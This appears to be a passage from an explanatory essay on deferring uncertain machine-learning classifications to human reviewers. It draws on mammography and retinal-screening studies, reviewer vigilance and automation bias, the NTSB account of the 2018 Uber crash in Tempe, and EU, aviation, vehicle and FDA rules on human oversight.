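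The rule might flag 80 of the 100 inputs if the missing sign makes them look unusual to the monitor. If the missing sign makes them look healthy, as it did to the one-feature X-ray detector, the rule flags them at the same 5% rate as everything else.

| | Missing sign looks unusual | Missing sign looks healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Missed patients flagged | 80 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| All scans flagged | 5,075 | 5,000 |
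| Flagged scans per missed patient | 63 | 1,000 |
| Missed patients rescued | 56 | 3 or 4 |
| Reading time | 210 hours | 207 hours |
| Reading time per patient rescued | under 4 hours | about 60 hours |

The reading times assume 149 seconds per scan. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a test in which radiologists took 146 or 149 seconds per mammogram, depending on whether they had AI support.

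The reviewers' workload is almost the same in both columns, so a manager who sees only the number of reviews can't tell which situation the programme is in. In the second situation, reviewing 5,000 randomly chosen scans would rescue just as many patients.

The other two steps reduce the benefit further. If reviewers reach 95% of the flagged scans in time and doctors act on 90% of the findings, the number of rescued patients falls from 56 to 48. If reviewers also wrongly suspect disease in 4% of the flagged healthy scans, about 200 healthy people go on to further tests.

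### Clinical tests of deferral

Published results for deferral in medicine are mostly favourable. Google DeepMind (2023) describes CoDoC, a system that decides whether to accept a model's reading of a medical image or hand the case to a clinician, based on the model's confidence score (*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026). In a British breast-screening programme, two people read each mammogram and arbitration settles their disagreements. Compared with that procedure, CoDoC cut false positives by 25% at the same false-negative rate and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. The test used past cases, and Google DeepMind calls the setting "hypothetical".

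CoDoC can learn that clinicians outperform the model when the model's score falls in a certain range. But like any rule based on that score, it can't distinguish a diseased patient from a healthy one with the same score.

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar idea on German mammograms. The system labels a scan "normal" if its score is below a lower threshold and issues a warning if the score is above an upper one. A radiologist decides the rest without seeing the system's output. The table gives results for 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two screening sites that had supplied no training data. Specificity is the share of healthy women who were cleared.

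| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations correctly cleared by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, most examinations cleared | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, highest sensitivity | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI did worse than a radiologist when it decided every case, but referring some cases to a radiologist produced better results than either achieved alone. Leibig and colleagues also checked subgroups defined by breast density, lesion size and type of finding. The AI alone lost sensitivity in several subgroups, but referral caused no significant loss in any.

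These results provide less evidence about cancers without the usual signs, because the data included only cancers that at least one of two radiologists had detected. The researchers had no records of cancers that both had missed, and a tumour without its usual signs is more likely than most to be among them. The main setting also places the lower threshold so that 97% of the cancers in a validation set score above it. The system confidently labels the other 3% normal, and in the simulation no radiologist corrects those labels. Referral still gave better results because the system's warnings flagged cancers that a single radiologist had missed. Vara, the company behind the system, funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

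Radiologists have since used this approach in practice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, published in 2025, covers 463,094 women in the German programme. In this non-randomised study, radiologists who used such software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those who didn't, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests.

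The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard double reading or to screening in which software decided whether one radiologist or two should read each mammogram. Results published in 2026 showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screening rounds in women whom screening had cleared. The trial provides better evidence about missed cancers than a simulation can, but it supports a cautious form of automation, because a radiologist still looked at every mammogram.

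Deferral can save far more work when the model decides most cases. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a 2025 study of liver scarring, deferral reduced the number of scans that radiologists had to assess by 73.7% to 92.0%. The radiologists were better at recognising advanced scarring and the model was better at recognising early scarring, so each could compensate for the other's weakness. When an input lacks its class's distinguishing pattern, a reviewer can compensate for the model's weakness only by using evidence that the model does not have.

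### Ungradable photographs in Thai eye clinics

A reviewer may also be unavailable. When Google tested a system in Thailand for detecting diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that can cause blindness, the country had about 200 retinal specialists for around 4.5 million patients. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. Without the system, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the pictures to a specialist. They sent pictures that looked normal to them in batches covering several weeks, and the results took another week or two.

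The system gave an answer within minutes. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than 20% of the images for poor quality, according to *A “Do No Harm” Novel Safety Checklist and Research Approach*. Clinics told patients whose photographs were rejected to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which could mean losing a day's work. Some nurses believed that the rejected photographs showed no disease, and some spent time retaking or editing them.

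If a fifth of 4.5 million patients needed a specialist once a year, each of the 200 specialists would see 4,500 of them, or about 18 every working day. A rule that looks cautious on a test set can therefore overload the specialists it depends on. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) similarly warns that a model with high sensitivity and low specificity can increase clinicians' workload.

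*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the researchers changed the procedure during the study. Eye specialists began to review each ungradable photograph alongside the patient's records before the patient had to travel, so they could use information that the photograph didn't contain.

In a larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, specialists checked every image as a safety measure, not just the rejected ones. The system's accuracy for sight-threatening retinopathy was 94.7%. Of 7,651 patients, 31.5% were referred for eye disease, poor vision or an ungradable image. Because the specialists' checks protected patients from confident errors, the study doesn't show how safe the clinics would be if specialists saw only rejected images. A quality threshold can catch a blurred photograph, but it would accept a sharp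 one in which the disease lacks its usual sign.

### Reviewers who expect a normal scan

The 70% success rate in the invented programme may be too high, because people tend to miss targets more often when the targets are rare. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searching cluttered pictures missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. The volunteers weren't radiologists, but radiologists in the German screening programme also read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no cancer.

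In the invented programme, 45 of the flagged scans are from patients who have the usual sign. Disease is therefore present in 125 of 5,075 flagged scans (2.5%) in the first case and 50 of 5,000 (1%) in the second. If the rarity of disease lowered the reviewers' success rate from 70% to 50%, they would rescue 40 patients instead of 56 in the first case. A more selective rule might help reviewers by reducing the number of scans and raising the share that show disease.

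The model's answer can also mislead reviewers. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category for about 80% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. A doctor who sees "98% normal" beside a flagged scan might likewise accept a wrong answer.

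Clinicians may also distrust a system that is right. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* warns of both errors, and the liver study notes that senior radiologists may put their own judgement first. *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 randomised trial of clinicians working with a language model, suggests that poor collaboration may now limit the use of AI in diagnosis more than model accuracy does.

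Hiding the classifier's label until the reviewer has decided reduces the label's influence on the reviewer. In the German design, radiologists don't see the system's assessment of the cases it refers to them, and a warning appears only after a radiologist has given a low rating to a mammogram the system classified as suspicious.

Hiding the model's label from a reviewer doesn't help if the reviewer looks for the same missing sign as the model. The reviewer's accuracy on typical cases, such as pigmented melanomas, is then a poor estimate of $r$.

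### The Tempe crash

The operator of a self-driving car may have two seconds to review an input, whereas a radiologist can usually read a scan the next day. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the car's software did. The software could label an object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other".

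| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | stationary, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

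The software never labelled her a pedestrian. It discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed, so it couldn't detect that she was walking steadily into the car's path.

The NTSB says the system didn't label her a pedestrian because she wasn't near a crosswalk and the design didn't allow for jaywalking. If that is right, a crosswalk may have been part of the distinguishing pattern of "pedestrian" for this system. But the NTSB didn't analyse the classifier's features in its report, and it also states that the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but didn't assume that they meant to cross there. The bicycle may also have contributed to the wrong labels.

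The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to hold back from braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The car did not alert the operator when this delay began, and it travelled about 60 feet before the delay ended. By then, the software couldn't prevent the collision within its braking limit, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. At 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

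The operator was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. The car was travelling at 39 mph. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

The NTSB names the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also criticises how Uber had organised her job. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. According to research cited in the report, people become worse at noticing an automated system's failures as those failures become rarer. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars about five months before the crash, and supervisors rarely checked video from the operator-facing cameras.

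The software flagged the problem too late, the operator, who served as the reviewer, was not watching, and her correction had almost no time to take effect. The label had already changed twice by 4.2 seconds before impact, and the software could have treated those changes as a warning. An alert then would have given an attentive operator some time to respond. Slowing the car then would have given her more time, and would have helped even if she never looked up.

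A safe interim action is what the system does until someone decides how to handle a rejected input. For a car, it may be slowing down, though a sudden stop can also cause a collision. For a scan, it means leaving the result open until someone reads the scan, instead of reporting "normal". After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's history when its label changed and gradually removed the one-second delay. It also allowed the car to brake to reduce the force of a collision, put a second operator back in each car and added cameras that sent an alert when the operator looked away.

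### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them safely. The design must also help overseers stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

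These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so unless a regulator asks for measurements, a company could satisfy its wording with a reviewer who catches 3 of the 100 missed patients.

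Cars and aircraft fall mainly under their own safety laws. Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning, developers should define the conditions in which a model performs as intended. The system should monitor whether the range and distribution of its inputs stay within those conditions and alert users when they don't. Such monitoring would help with fog or a dirty lens but would do little for an input that looks ordinary.

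For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design can't handle the situation. The Tempe crash is an example, since the car's software reported no faults during the trip. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies safety engineering to AI components in vehicles and to the data used to train them.

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the car to start a manoeuvre that minimises risk if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. The car must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre, which gives the driver several times as long as the Tempe operator would have had.

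In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's advice on this is not binding. In principles published in 2021, the FDA and the British and Canadian regulators recommended evaluating the clinician and the software together. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that manufacturers report performance for relevant subgroups. A manufacturer that followed both recommendations could measure how often clinicians correct the software on patients who lack the usual sign, but neither document requires that test.

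### When deferral can support a safety argument

A safety argument uses evidence to explain why a system is safe enough to use. Deferral can be part of it if the developer can justify a success rate for each step in the chain. These rates multiply, so four equally reliable steps must each succeed 97.4% of the time for review to correct 90% of the errors.

The developer has to measure $f$ on inputs that lack the distinguishing pattern, because it can't be inferred from the rule's average performance. If the rule flags 80 of 100 such inputs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 87%, and the argument should use the lower end. Without testing such inputs, the developer has no evidence that the rule flags these errors more often than any other input.

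Reviewers' capacity matters as much as their accuracy. The 5,075 flagged scans in the invented programme average about 20 per working day over a year. If reviewers manage 18 a day, the backlog after a year is 575 scans, more than six weeks' work. The rule's threshold therefore has to suit the number of reviewers available on a bad day. Where delay causes harm, the system needs an interim action that stays safe for as long as the backlog lasts.

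To measure $r$, the developer should test reviewers at their normal working pace, with disease as rare as it will be in use. One way is to mix old scans with known diagnoses into the queue without telling reviewers which they are. Some of these should lack the usual sign. Reviewers who do badly on the scans without the sign may need different evidence, such as an earlier scan or a second test, more than extra time.

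Someone must also have the authority to act on the reviewer's decision, because a correct reading doesn't help if nobody reads it and acts on it. The organisation should record how often someone acts on these decisions.

Reviewing flagged inputs never reveals the errors that the rule failed to flag. In the invented programme's worse case, 95 missed patients are among the 95,000 unflagged scans. A random audit of 3,000 of those scans would include about three of the missed patients, and reviewers with a 70% success rate would find about two. Later diagnoses usually provide the same information with less work, which is why interval cancers are useful for judging a screening programme.

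If a developer can't show these things, deferral may still improve average results, but the safety argument has to depend on a safeguard that works without the reviewer. Volvo had equipped the Tempe car with one, automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during autonomous driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors and no response from the driver. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.
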